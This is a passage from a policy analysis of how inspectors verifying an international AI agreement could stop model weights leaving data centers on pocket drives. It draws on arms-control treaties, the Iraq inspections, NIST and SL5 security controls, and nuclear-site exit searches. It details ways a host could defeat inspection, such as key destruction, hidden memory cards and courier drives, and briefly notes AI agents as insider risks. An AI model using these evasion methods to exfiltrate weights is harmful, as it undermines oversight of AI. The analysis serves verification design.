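On its own, paragraph 27 seems to offer a way around the exemption by letting a willing host agree to personnel screening. It allows additional exit procedures if the inspectors and the host agree on them, and its open-ended list of examples includes sensors, random selective access and sample analysis. A metal detector is a sensor. Random selective access usually means that inspectors choose a certain share of the buildings and look only at those, but the same method would work for screening one in every ten people at a gate.

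Whether paragraph 30 forbids this depends on whom it protects. If it protects the host state, "not subject to inspection" means that the host has no duty to submit its people to a search, so it can waive the protection and allow one. If it protects the individuals, their government can't waive it for them.

The wording somewhat favors the second reading. Other rules in Part X, such as the 84-hour limit on inspections, make an explicit exception for agreement, but paragraph 30 does not. The American analysis describes the paragraph as "prohibiting" inspections of individuals and links it to a constitutional right, and such rights belong to persons. The best argument for the other reading is that the procedure is meant to let an accused state clear itself, so it would be odd if the treaty stopped an innocent host from offering more proof than it had to.

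The host could offer that proof without settling the legal question by having its own guards screen the staff under domestic law while the inspectors watched. Paragraph 47 already lets the two sides negotiate activities that the host will perform itself, although it covers access inside the site, not the exits. Individual employees could also volunteer to be searched. It seems much harder to argue that the host's agreement under paragraph 27 would allow inspectors to search an unwilling employee themselves.

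All of these routes need the host's consent, so they work best with hosts that have nothing to hide. A guilty host could refuse, citing paragraph 30. The inspectors' final report must assess how far the host cooperated, so it might mention the refusal, but this would be weak evidence of guilt because the treaty plainly exempts the people in question. The inspectors must also start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and searching somebody's pockets would be among the last they could try. An AI agreement that copied Part X and relied on paragraph 27 to deal with memory cards would in effect leave the matter to the host.

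### Missiles and nuclear tests

Inspectors at missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, also based inspectors' rights over vehicles and containers on the size of a missile or its stages. Searching people would have been pointless under either treaty, since even a single stage is several meters long.

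The timing rules in these treaties are more useful for AI than the size rules. As well as permanent monitoring at the factories, both treaties allowed short-notice visits to declared bases. Under the INF Treaty, the inspectors named the base after landing in the country. Within an hour of that, the host had to stop all missiles, stages and launchers from leaving the base, and keep them there until the inspectors arrived. This relied on the host to enforce the rule honestly, though satellites might spot a missile on the road during those hours.

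One hour is much better than the 24 that can pass under the chemical rules before anyone has to start a traffic log. That speed was possible because these were declared military bases, where a commander could close the gate after one telephone call. Large data centers also have guarded entrances and a security desk, so a similar order could probably take effect almost as quickly. But satellites could not detect whether an engineer had taken a drive home before then.

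The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, gives inspectors no power to search people leaving a site. Its inspection protocol also has no system of exit monitoring like the one in the chemical convention. Inspectors would search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers for signs of an underground explosion. They could listen for aftershocks, measure radioactivity, take environmental samples and eventually drill. They could arrive as late as six days after the request. They don't need to control who or what leaves, because people can't remove evidence such as a cavity in the rock or radioactive gas that has seeped out of the ground.

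Inspectors have the easiest job when they look for evidence that nobody can carry off the site, as they do under the test ban. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be the hardware-based record of computation discussed earlier, which isn't ready.

### Papers in Iraq

Iraq is the one case in which international inspectors repeatedly sought evidence that a person could carry. In April 1991, after a coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear inspections, and a new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. In August, Resolution 707 demanded that Iraq give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any areas, facilities, equipment, records and means of transportation they wished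 to see.

That list goes well beyond the chemical convention, which was still being negotiated at the time. The list doesn't exempt private cars or anybody's luggage. It doesn't expressly mention searches of people, but inspectors took the broad word "records" to cover papers wherever they found them.

The first chase was after trucks carrying huge magnets and other parts of machines for enriching uranium. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers kept an IAEA team out of a military site near Baghdad. A few days later, the inspectors caught up with a convoy leaving another site with the same kind of cargo. The Iraqis fired shots into the air, but the inspectors took photographs. Because the equipment was large, inspectors could detect it being moved even when guards kept them outside.

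In September, another IAEA team searching for documents entered offices of the secret nuclear weapons program in Baghdad without warning. The documents it found included a progress report on the design of a bomb. Iraqi officials took some of the papers back by force on the first day. At a second building the next day, the inspectors refused to hand over what they had collected, so the Iraqis would not let them leave with it. The 44 inspectors spent four days in the parking lot, sleeping in and around their vehicles, while the Security Council pressured Iraq. They left with the documents after agreeing to inventory them with the Iraqis.

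In this episode the host controlled what left the site. The inspectors had stronger legal powers than any arms inspectorate before them, but armed Iraqi guards still decided who could drive out of the parking lot. Foreign inspectors at an American or Chinese data center would be in the same position. They could watch the gate, but only the host's police could stop anyone there.

The few boxes of documents in the parking lot gave the IAEA direct proof that Iraq had been trying to build a nuclear weapon, which Iraq had denied, and helped the agency understand how the program worked. A training log might do the same for an AI inspector, and it would take up far less room.

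Iraq hid much of the rest of its archive off site. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected in August 1995. Later that month, Iraqi officials led UNSCOM to a chicken farm that had belonged to him and handed over boxes containing more than half a million pages, along with microfiches and computer diskettes. Inspectors had been in the country for more than four years without finding them. Checks at the gates of weapons plants could not have caught the boxes, because they had left long before or had never been at any site the inspectors were watching.

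The closest parallel to someone carrying out a pocket drive occurred on 25 September 1997, when an UNSCOM team made a surprise visit to a food-testing laboratory in Baghdad. Diane Seaman, the American microbiologist who led the team, came in by a back entrance, met men hurrying out with briefcases, and took the briefcases from them. They contained papers from the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam Hussein and which UNSCOM suspected of hiding weapons. Some of the papers referred to biological tests. When inspectors tried to follow up the find at the organization's premises that night, Iraqi guards turned them back.

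This is the closest historical precedent for inspectors stopping people at an exit and taking storage media from them. It worked because the team came without notice, an inspector happened to use the right staircase, the briefcases were easy to see, and the couriers panicked. Couriers carrying memory cards could have hidden them in their socks and walked past her. The find was also less important than it first appeared. Iraq said the papers were records of testing the leadership's food for poison, and they never led inspectors to a hidden weapons program.

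UNSCOM left Iraq at the end of 1998, and its successor, UNMOVIC, began work four years later with stronger powers. Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002 let UNMOVIC and the IAEA freeze a site by declaring exclusion zones that included the surrounding areas and the roads in and out. Iraq had to suspend ground and air movement in these zones "so that nothing is changed in or taken out of a site being inspected". The resolution also repeated the inspectors' right to see any records and means of transport, and added a right to interview anyone they chose in private.

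A freeze on departures keeps small evidence, such as a memory card, inside the site until inspectors can look for it, so they don't have to search people at the gate. It also keeps the staff inside, and they need to eat, sleep and go home to their children. A freeze of a few hours would be tolerable at a data center, where technicians already work in shifts. But the chemical timetable allows 72 hours between the inspectors' arrival at the perimeter and their access to the building, and a freeze that long would amount to detaining the staff.

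On 16 January 2003, inspectors searched the Baghdad home of an Iraqi physicist and found a box of documents, many of them about using lasers to enrich uranium. Later that month, Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that the box held some 3,000 pages. He said the find supported a long-standing concern that Iraq was distributing documents to private homes, where inspectors would struggle to find them. Iraq replied that the scientist had merely taken his own work home.

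The IAEA's closer review favored the scientist. On 14 February its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the documents, about 2,000 pages, added some detail but concerned activities and sites the agency already knew about. They appeared to be the scientist's personal files, and nothing in them changed the agency's conclusions about the laser program.

Blix's worry was still reasonable. People take work home for both innocent and guilty reasons, and the papers look identical either way. An AI inspectorate would face this problem constantly, since engineers' laptops are full of code, settings and results from past training runs. It would need a way to tell a violator's archive from an ordinary employee's clutter. In Iraq, experts took about a month to make that judgment for a single box.

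### Powers imposed on a defeated state

The inspectors in Iraq could take briefcases and search homes because Iraq had lost a war. The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without that state's consent. It also kept a severe trade embargo in place until Iraq complied. Iraq had no chance to negotiate an exemption for its staff and no right to withdraw. When it obstructed inspectors, it risked air strikes, which the United States and Britain carried out in December 1998.

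In a voluntary treaty, by contrast, states write the rules knowing that inspectors may one day use them at home, as the American negotiators of the chemical convention clearly did. Resolution 707 was adopted in New York in August 1991, one month after the United States and its partners had put forward their text on challenge inspections in Geneva. The United States voted to let inspectors open every vehicle in Iraq, but chose its wording in Geneva so that inspectors would have no such right in America.

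The powers also achieved less than their wording suggested. Iraq kept inspectors out of some buildings at gunpoint, and the largest collection of documents came to light because of a defection. The strongest evidence for searching people at exits is one lucky encounter on a back staircase. It shows that couriers do carry evidence out during surprise inspections, but it gives very little indication of how often a systematic check would catch them.

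A further obstacle for AI is that the United States and China, which have the most advanced data centers, can each veto Security Council resolutions. The Council could therefore never impose a resolution like 1441 on either of them. Inspectors will be able to check the pockets of American or Chinese engineers only if their governments agree in advance.

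## How do data centers keep storage media from leaving?

Data center operators already try to keep drives from leaving, because the drives hold customers' files and, at AI facilities, model weights. They closely track the drives they own, but have a harder time with a memory card that an employee brings from home, because it isn't in any inventory. Most of their rules are also designed to stop thieves working against the company. During an inspection, the company itself may want to get data out, and it runs the inventory, the cameras and the guards.

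### The life of one drive

Details vary between operators, but a well-run site typically tracks and encrypts its solid-state drives. When a drive arrives, staff scan its serial number into an inventory, and the technician who installs it in a server records the rack and slot. The server can read the serial number electronically, so software can compare the inventory with the drives in the racks and raise an alert when one disappears. The drive or the storage software encrypts all the data, and a separate system holds the keys.

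Drives fail routinely at this scale, and Guo and Tomlinson point out that a storage system can hide a failed disk so that the training job continues. This also makes it easier to remove a drive unnoticed, because technicians pull drives all the time and nothing stops working when they do.

The technician locks the failed drive in a container until someone erases or shreds it. The inventory entry stays open until that person records the serial number again. The weak point is the trip from the rack to the shredder, when a technician could pocket the drive and report it as destroyed. NIST's SP 800-53, the main American catalog of security controls, addresses this with an optional rule that requires two technically qualified people to carry out the erasure together. The catalog also describes what a full erasure record contains, including which files were on the drive, the method, the date and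 time, and the names of the people who approved, performed and verified the work. Inspectors could use these records to spot, for example, a batch of drives erased the night before their visit.

A drive stolen from the racks would be of little use to a thief. Large storage systems usually spread each file over many drives, so a single drive holds only pieces, and encryption makes those pieces unreadable without the key. An engineer with legitimate access to the model would get more by copying the working files onto their own memory card.

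### Erasing a drive by losing its key

NIST's guidance on erasure is a separate document, SP 800-88, and the current version is Revision 2 of September 2025. It has three levels:

- Clearing overwrites the space that a user can normally reach, which defeats simple recovery tools.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory, but can leave the drive usable.
- Destroying, for example by shredding, makes recovery infeasible and ruins the drive as well.

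The revision leaves most of the technical detail to other standards and concentrates on how an organization should run its erasure program.

Solid-state drives are hard to erase. They spread new data across spare areas of the chip to reduce wear, so overwriting a file may leave an older copy untouched. SP 800-53 includes an optional ban on media that resist erasure and gives solid-state drives and USB devices as examples, but an AI data center could hardly operate under that ban.

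If everything on the drive is encrypted, the operator can purge it by destroying the key, which takes seconds however large the drive is.

This is a problem for inspectors, because a host that follows good practice and encrypts everything could make a whole hall of drives unreadable without removing one. A specialist who examined the drives afterward would find only scrambled data unless a copy of the key had survived. Every drive would still be in its slot and match the inventory. Media accountability shows that no registered drive has left, but it can't show that the data is still readable or that nobody has copied it.

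### What NIST's catalog requires at the exit

US federal agencies have to use SP 800-53, and many companies follow it because they sell to the government or because it is a convenient checklist. Its controls are sorted into 20 families, of which media protection (MP) and physical and environmental protection (PE) matter most here. The table shows how the main controls in these two families would apply to an employee's own memory card.

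| Control | What the operator does | Would it stop the employee's own card? |
|---|---|---|
| MP-2, media access | Limits who may use which storage media | No |
| MP-5, media transport | Protects media outside controlled areas and records their movements | Only if the employee declares it |
| MP-6, media sanitization | Erases media before disposal or reuse | No |
| MP-7, media use | Restricts or bans kinds of media, such as USB sticks | Yes, if the operator has blocked the ports |
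| PE-3(2), perimeter checks | Checks for data or equipment on the way out | Yes, if the check finds it |
| PE-16, delivery and removal | Authorizes and records equipment that enters or leaves | Only if the employee declares it |

Most of these controls protect media that the organization knows about. Other governments have copied the approach. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, for example, has its own version of MP-2, which restricts the use of media, including flash drives and removable disks, to certain people or roles.

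MP-7 is the most useful of the media controls against small cards because it applies before a copy is made. An operator can fit a physical cage over a computer's ports, disable or remove the ports, block writing to portable drives, or accept only approved devices. The control also bans portable drives that have no identifiable owner. These measures make copying harder for a lone engineer, but they would do little against a host whose managers wanted the copy made, since they could have an administrator switch a port back on.

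PE-3(2) is the only control in the table specifically about searching for data at an exit. It calls for security checks at the physical perimeter "for exfiltration of information or removal of system components". The perimeter can be the facility's or the computer system's, so an operator may put the check at the server room door, the building door or the fence.

The operator also decides how thorough the checks are, how often they happen and whether they are random. An operator that checked every twentieth person would comply. A courier would then have a 95% chance of leaving without a check, and a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row. NIST also publishes three standard sets of controls, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. None of them includes PE-3(2), so an operator can meet the full high-impact set without checking anyone for storage media.

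Other physical controls produce records that could help inspectors. Under PE-3, operators keep logs of entry and exit points. An optional part of PE-6 covers video of chosen areas, which staff keep for a set time and review at intervals but don't have to watch live. Because these records would already exist when an inspection was called, they could cover the hours or days before inspectors arrived. The host could edit or delete them, but would need to explain any gap in the footage.

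### The 2026 drafts stop short of the gate

In July 2026 NIST published two drafts that might have filled these gaps. SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, is specifically about AI data centers and treats insiders as a critical risk. It warns that employees, contractors or administrators could misuse their access to steal models, that data can leave very quickly, and that companies often adopt AI hardware and software faster than they can develop security rules for them. It also counts AI agents as insiders, because they act on their own inside the system.

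The draft proposes remedies that are nearly all digital. One is "zero trust", in which the system checks every user, device and request afresh instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The draft also recommends human approval for critical actions and hardware that keeps data encrypted while it is in use. None of these measures would detect a memory card hidden in a sock, partly because the draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and the personnel to a related project.

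The second draft revises NIST's storage guidance, SP 800-209. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026) lists physical theft and careless disposal of storage media among the threats, and it has separate groups of controls for people, for physically secure storage and for the physical interfaces of storage equipment. This is closer to the problem of the pocket drive, but the guidance covers storage systems of every kind, and an operator would have to work out for itself what a model worth billions of dollars requires.

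Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) treats any equipment that someone brings into a data center as a security risk if it can store, record or transmit data. It also suggests placing cooling and power equipment outside the server hall so that fewer technicians need to go in, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to check at the exit. It recommends leaving racks and rooms unlabeled or labeling them in code to frustrate attackers, but this would also hinder inspectors, who would need the host's help to find a particular machine.

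### What the cloud companies say they do

Of the three largest cloud companies, Microsoft has published the clearest description of an exit check. Its documentation for Azure, its cloud service, describes full-body metal detection for anyone entering or leaving the server floor, where only approved devices are allowed, and another security scan for people leaving the data center. It mentions no exemption for staff.

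Google's overview of its security design lists metal detection among the physical protections for its server floors, along with biometric identification, cameras and laser-based intrusion detection. The list does not specify whether guards screen people on entry, exit or both. Amazon's public account is mostly about the drives. Amazon Web Services classifies devices that store customer data as critical throughout their life, retires them using the techniques in SP 800-88, and keeps them under its control until it has done so.

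Outsiders can't easily tell how well these measures work. Independent auditors visit cloud data centers, and customers can usually read the audit reports if they agree to keep them confidential. But auditors mainly check that the company does what it has described. They might look at the metal detector and the guards' records, but they would not normally try to smuggle out a memory card. The companies also don't publish what guards do after an alarm, how often they find anything, or how sensitive the detectors are. Sensitivity matters because a walk-through detector that reliably catches a full-size server drive may well miss a memory card.

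The published descriptions also leave some questions about exemptions open, such as whether to screen ambulance crews and firefighters, who have to get in and out quickly, and who screens the guards. Inspectors would need written answers before they relied on a company's own screening.

Many AI companies also rent space in other companies' buildings, where the landlord and tenant share responsibility for security. Equinix, which runs data centers for many tenants, offers them two kinds of badge reader for leaving a locked cage of servers. One only logs people leaving, while the other controls the lock, so people must use it to get out. Neither checks what people are carrying, although tenants may add their own devices. The reader that controls the lock also needs emergency exit hardware and, where local rules require it, a link to the fire system. Any exit check must let people out during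 a fire, so a false alarm could let a whole shift leave unchecked.

Inspectors may have to deal with two host companies, because the landlord might control the front door and its cameras while the tenant controls the cage and its inventory. An agreement that bound only the AI developer would give inspectors no say in how the building's exit is controlled.

### The SL5 Standard

The strictest published security plan for an AI data center is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a voluntary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that RAND proposed in 2024. A facility at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states, backed by the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the draft, wants AI developers to be able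 to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of its researchers, the team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading AI developers.

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) came out in March. The June update contains 43 controls in ten families. The controls build on SP 800-53 and cover what developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips.

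The plan has two layers. The outer layer is the SL5 network, which has no connection to any outside network, including the internet, but can link several data centers and offices over encrypted lines. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, the systems that work directly with the most sensitive models. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. All the equipment in both layers sits in hardened rooms called red zones, which Thiergart and colleagues model on American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

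Several of the rules affect someone who wants to carry data out:

- Every entry and exit of a red zone has a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip through behind a colleague.
- At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and anyone with a lower clearance needs a constant escort.
- Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.
- Only approved and signed programs may run in a weight enclave, and engineers can't write and try out code there.

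Together these rules would make it hard for one engineer to copy a model. The engineer would need an approved program that could write to a card, and would have to use it in front of a colleague. But the rules do much less to stop someone from carrying the card out in a pocket. Taken literally, the ban on wireless devices keeps out phones but not memory cards, which have no radio. The two-person rule applies inside the room and does not require anyone to check a colleague at the door. It also fails if both people cooperate in the copying, as they would if their employer had ordered it.

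The draft does not require searches of people as they leave, and media protection is not among its ten control families. These omissions may matter less than they seem to. Thiergart and colleagues note that an SL5 site would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, and they plan to base the complete version on the Defense Department's rules for classified cloud systems. The draft also focuses on measures with long lead times, which excludes rules for handling drives because an operator can write them in a few weeks.

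Screening people is different because it needs floor space, power and room to queue, which are much cheaper to include before the concrete is poured. The vestibules would be a natural place for it, since they already hold people between two locked doors. A builder who followed version 0.1 closely could easily make them too small for a scanner.

Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the facility meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification. A certificate signed by the host's own security chief would give a foreign inspector very little assurance.

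### A cap on outgoing data

In the SL5 Standard, the outgoing speed cap applies to each weight enclave. Hardware enforces the cap, so it holds even if an attacker has taken over the software. The cap works because a model is much larger than the answers it produces. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an operator would need other controls if this were not true.

The draft does not suggest a figure for the cap. To make the theft of a 1 TB model take a year, an operator would have to limit outgoing data to about 32 kilobytes per second, or 2.7 GB per day. At that rate, copying out the half-gigabyte adapter described earlier would still take less than four and a half hours, and the 43 MB of settings and counters that could incriminate a training run would take 23 minutes. The cap alone would not stop these transfers, but the draft adds monitoring for hidden or unusual traffic, which might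 catch them.

A file that got out of the enclave would still be on the closed SL5 network, but that network can include the developer's offices, perhaps in another city. An engineer there might copy the file to a memory card and leave through a door that no inspector was watching. The offices would have to be red zones too, but an inspection perimeter around the data center would not include them.

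AI developers have adopted part of this approach. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for a new model in May 2025, it announced early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The SL5 Standard's acknowledgments also list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the Task Force notes that being listed does not imply endorsement.

In public statements from 2025 and 2026, developers say far more about networks and software than about USB sticks or searches at the door. This is at most weak evidence that they neglect drives, because many companies block USB ports on work computers without announcing it, and describing exit checks in detail would mainly help thieves. But inspectors could not assume that a developer already had such controls, and would have to ask.

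### Drives that are supposed to leave

The cap is a problem when developers need to move a whole model from one site to another, as they sometimes do. The SL5 Standard does not allow a direct network connection between two weight enclaves. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, with "appropriate physical safeguards" that the draft does not specify. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* keeps this rule in its June text.

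At the most secure AI data centers, carrying a drive through the door would be part of the job, and might happen every day. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of a training run split between sites that exchange updates once a day on physical media. Even for a trillion-parameter model, a full set of updates at 16 bits per parameter would fit on a single pocket drive. Moving updates by hand would be a big change from current practice. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can train a model together almost in real time.

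Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even doubly encrypted lines between distant sites can keep out the most capable states. If the lines can't, still more of the traffic would have to go by courier, and deliveries would increase.

An inspector at the gate could not tell a courier carrying the day's training updates from one carrying a prohibited model, because both would have an encrypted drive and a valid transfer form. The inspector could not read either drive without the key, and the host could reasonably refuse to provide it because the drive might hold the host's most valuable secret. A dishonest host could therefore send out prohibited weights on the next scheduled delivery, without having to hide a memory card on someone.

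Ordinary media accountability helps a little here. An older edition of SP 800-53, which STIG Viewer reproduces, has an optional rule that a named custodian must be responsible for storage media throughout any journey outside controlled areas. Inspectors could use a log of these journeys to see how many drives usually leave, how large they are, who takes them and where they go. Five extra deliveries on the day of the call would then be suspicious, but a single delivery at the usual time would not be, whatever was on the drive.

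Inspectors could ask the host to stop all deliveries until the inspection ended. A site that exchanged updates once a day would miss three or four exchanges during an 84-hour inspection like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That would be expensive, because thousands of chips would sit idle or do less useful work, but the host could plan for it. An agreement would need to settle this in advance, because a site built to the SL5 Standard would have a legitimate reason to send drives out during the inspection, when inspectors would most want them to stay.

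## How do nuclear and classified sites search people on the way out?

American plants that hold weapons-usable uranium or plutonium must search every worker at least twice on the way out, which is far more than any data center standard requires. These searches have a good chance of working because the material gives off radiation, and shielding it takes metal. Classified facilities are more like AI data centers, since paper and data give off no such signal. The rules for classified facilities allow occasional bag checks, and since 2000 several of their staff have walked out with secrets.

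### Two searches for every worker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear sites in the United States. Its strictest rules, in Part 73 of its regulations, cover plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235, once a site holds enough of them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional requirements for physical protection at non-power reactors* contains the formula for working out the amount:

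grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

The threshold is 5,000 grams, so a site reaches it with 5 kilograms of uranium-235 or 2 kilograms of plutonium. Two kilograms of plutonium metal would make a ball just under 6 centimeters across. Guards at nuclear sites are therefore also looking for something that could fit in a coat pocket, and a thief could carry it out in much smaller pieces.

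Workers at the most sensitive plants handle this material only inside a closed-off zone called a material access area. *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires everyone who leaves the zone to go through at least two separate searches for hidden material. At least two armed guards stand at each control point in use. Teams of two or more people search everything else that comes out, including tools and trash. Nobody on these teams may have access to the zone, so that a person who hides plutonium in a trash bag can't also be the one who checks it.

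The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Entry/Exit Control for Protected Areas, Vital Areas, and Material Access Areas* (1980) describes a search its staff considered acceptable. Each person walks through two sets of equipment, each watched by a different guard. Both sets include a radiation detector and a metal detector. Each metal detector should find 100 grams of nonferrous metal (metal without iron, such as lead) anywhere on the body at least 90% of the time, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

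If the two sets missed things independently, together they would find 99% of such objects. They would also stop about 2% of innocent people, or 20 in a workforce of 1,000. The real detection probability is probably lower, because a hiding place that defeats one metal detector will often defeat another of the same model.

When an alarm sounds, the person empties their pockets and walks through again. If it sounds a second time, guards search the person by hand or ask them to undress. Guards should confiscate any object they can't identify and delay the person until they know what it is.

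The guide also explains how to test the metal detector. About every 90 days, a guard carries a test object through it 30 times, and the detector passes outright only if it catches all 30. A detector that catches the object 90% of the time would do this in only about 4% of tests, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is higher. A detector that misses once must catch 39 out of 40, and one that misses twice, 48 out of 50. Someone also carries the object through every day, or preferably every shift. The large cloud companies publish nothing comparable about the metal detectors at their own exits.

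At research reactors and for less dangerous material, the Code of Federal Regulations sets lighter rules:

| What the site holds | What it must do with people leaving | What it must do with vehicles and packages leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-usable material above the threshold | Search everyone at least twice | Search all of them |
| The same, but only as an alloy or in capsules | Search everyone once, and some at random a second time | Search all of them |
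| Weapons-usable material above the threshold at a research reactor | Search everyone once, by hand or by machine | Search all of them |
| Material of moderate strategic significance | Nothing | Search some at random |

In the last row, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, guards check vehicles but not people. The research reactor rules also largely exempt material that gives off more than 1 gray of radiation per hour at one meter, presumably because anyone carrying it would soon be too ill to get far.

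Other countries set their own rules, with advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA recommends that people leaving the area that holds the most sensitive material be subject to search. Its 2020 guide to insider threats suggests that sites list the items nobody may bring in, which could include phones, tablets, other storage media and radiation shielding. Guards should treat every forbidden item they find as a sign of a possible theft attempt, since an insider may be testing how sensitive the detectors are.

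The IAEA also wants nuclear sites to keep searching people during evacuations and drills, because an insider could create an emergency as a distraction. This takes planning, as guards need somewhere outside the building to hold and check several hundred people.

The American rules also help keep inspections a surprise. A plant operator may not tell its employees that an NRC inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to. The chemical convention, by contrast, gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land in the country.

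### What guards can detect

Uranium and plutonium give off gamma rays. Plutonium also gives off neutrons, which are hard to block and stand out because there are so few in ordinary surroundings. A thief could wrap the material in lead to block the gamma rays, but the metal detector might find the lead. In its 2021 design handbook, the IAEA calls the combination of radiation and metal detectors essential for finding shielded material.

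This approach causes more false alarms. Lead is harder to detect than many other metals, so the metal detector has to be so sensitive that workers may need somewhere to take off their steel-toed shoes. The radiation detector can also react to somebody who recently had a medical scan with a radioactive tracer, although more expensive detectors can distinguish the tracer from nuclear material. Nuclear sites accept these problems because guards still get useful information from an alarm.

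Unlike nuclear material, a memory card gives off no radiation, so a thief doesn't need to shield it. A card holding a prohibited model weighs practically the same as a blank one. The 8 TB pocket drive described earlier weighs 42 grams in total, less than half the amount a metal detector should find according to the 1980 guide, and a microSD card weighs less than a gram.

A guard who found the card would not learn much either. Plutonium in someone's sock shows that a crime is under way, but people also carry memory cards for innocent reasons, and if the data is encrypted, the guard can't check it by plugging the card into a computer. The only simple rule for a guard to apply is a ban on all storage media, which also catches people who forgot about the card in their camera.

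Nuclear sites can also detect theft by measuring the material that remains, but copying a model leaves the original untouched. The IAEA warns that an insider could use an authorized shipment to remove extra material. Before nuclear material leaves an American plant, at least two people watch it being weighed and measured and check the seals on the container. A data center that sent out encrypted drives by courier could also use seals and witnesses, but weighing the drives would not reveal extra data. The witnesses would have to watch the copying and understand what they saw.

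Random checks also work much better against nuclear theft than against the theft of an AI model. Suppose guards search 10% of people leaving and always find what they are looking for. A thief who takes 2 kilograms of plutonium in 50-gram pieces needs 40 trips and has about a 1.5% chance of getting through all of them. Someone carrying a model out on a memory card has a 90% chance of getting through, because the theft takes only one trip.

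### Classified sites check some bags

American companies that hold classified government documents follow *Safeguarding classified information*, in Part 117 of the defense regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. They must have a system to deter and detect unauthorized removal of classified material. They must also post notices at the doors warning that they may inspect what people carry, unless those people are very unlikely to have had access to anything classified.

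The company decides where, how often and how thoroughly to inspect, and may choose people at random. It can inspect only in buildings or areas where classified work takes place, and it must get legal advice when writing its procedures. If technical measures can reasonably prevent removal, it doesn't need any other controls. A company could therefore comply while searching very few bags, or possibly none.

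The current text warns people of "an inspection of their personal", with a word missing. The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, has posted an older version of the rule that includes the word, "effects". The older version also says that inspections need not cover wallets, change purses, clothing or cosmetic cases, which are most of the places where somebody would carry a memory card. The current version drops this exemption but doesn't require anyone to look in those places.

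Inventory rules are stricter for paper than for files. Companies must number each top secret document, record when it leaves the site and carry out an inventory every year. They don't need to number top secret files individually if the files are on an approved computer system. This is sensible, since people constantly create and copy files, but it means an inventory wouldn't reveal that someone had made an extra copy.

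The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. People generally have to leave personal phones and smartwatches outside, often in lockers by the door. Approved devices are exempt, and the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8420.01* (2025) sets minimum security measures for the wireless ones. The ban depends mostly on people remembering which devices they are carrying and being honest about them.

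A letter from the Department of Energy (2024) shows how lenient enforcement can be at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons in New Mexico. When someone takes a phone into a security area, a security officer asks whether it was near any classified work. If the owner says no, the officer asks for permission to check it for an active call or photographs taken in the area. If the owner says yes, the officer checks it without needing permission. But even if the phone contained classified information, the laboratory had no process for confiscating it. The department told Triad, the company that runs the laboratory, to set up a process to ensure that such devices were wiped.

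This procedure is reasonable for absent-minded employees, who probably account for most of the phones. It would do little to stop a spy, who could decline the check.

### Three failures at Los Alamos

Los Alamos had good reason to be careful with storage media. On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, staff went to a vault to secure two hard drives that held nuclear weapons data for an emergency response team, and found them missing. Each drive was about the size of a deck of cards. The laboratory took more than three weeks to tell the Energy Department. On 16 June, the drives turned up behind a photocopier in an area that investigators had already searched.

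Only people on an approved list could enter the locked vault, but 26 of them could do so without an escort. Nobody had to sign for the drives, because the government had relaxed its accounting rules for secret material in the early 1990s. Investigators found no evidence of espionage and never publicly established who had moved the drives. The drives may never have left the building, in which case a search at the exit would have found nothing. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress who reviewed the incident for the government that September, were most worried about its effect on the morale and productivity of the staff, many of whom had come under suspicion.

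The laboratory then tightened its inventory, which led to a different failure. In July 2004, a count came up two disks short. The director stopped nearly all work at the laboratory, partly because of the disks and partly because a laser had injured a student's eye that month. Some work stayed suspended for months. Estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million.

In January 2005, the Energy Department announced that the disks had never existed. The control in place was the inventory, and it showed a loss that hadn't happened because someone had entered bar codes for disks that nobody had made. The department still cut the University of California's fee for running the laboratory, because the investigation had exposed serious weaknesses in its control of classified media.

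This makes a missing drive much harder for AI inspectors to interpret. An honest host's database of a hundred thousand drives could include a few that never existed, so a dishonest host could cite Los Alamos and blame its missing drives on a clerical error. The American government needed about six months to settle the Los Alamos case, even with full access to its own laboratory and help from the FBI, whereas a challenge inspection on the chemical weapons model lasts 84 hours.

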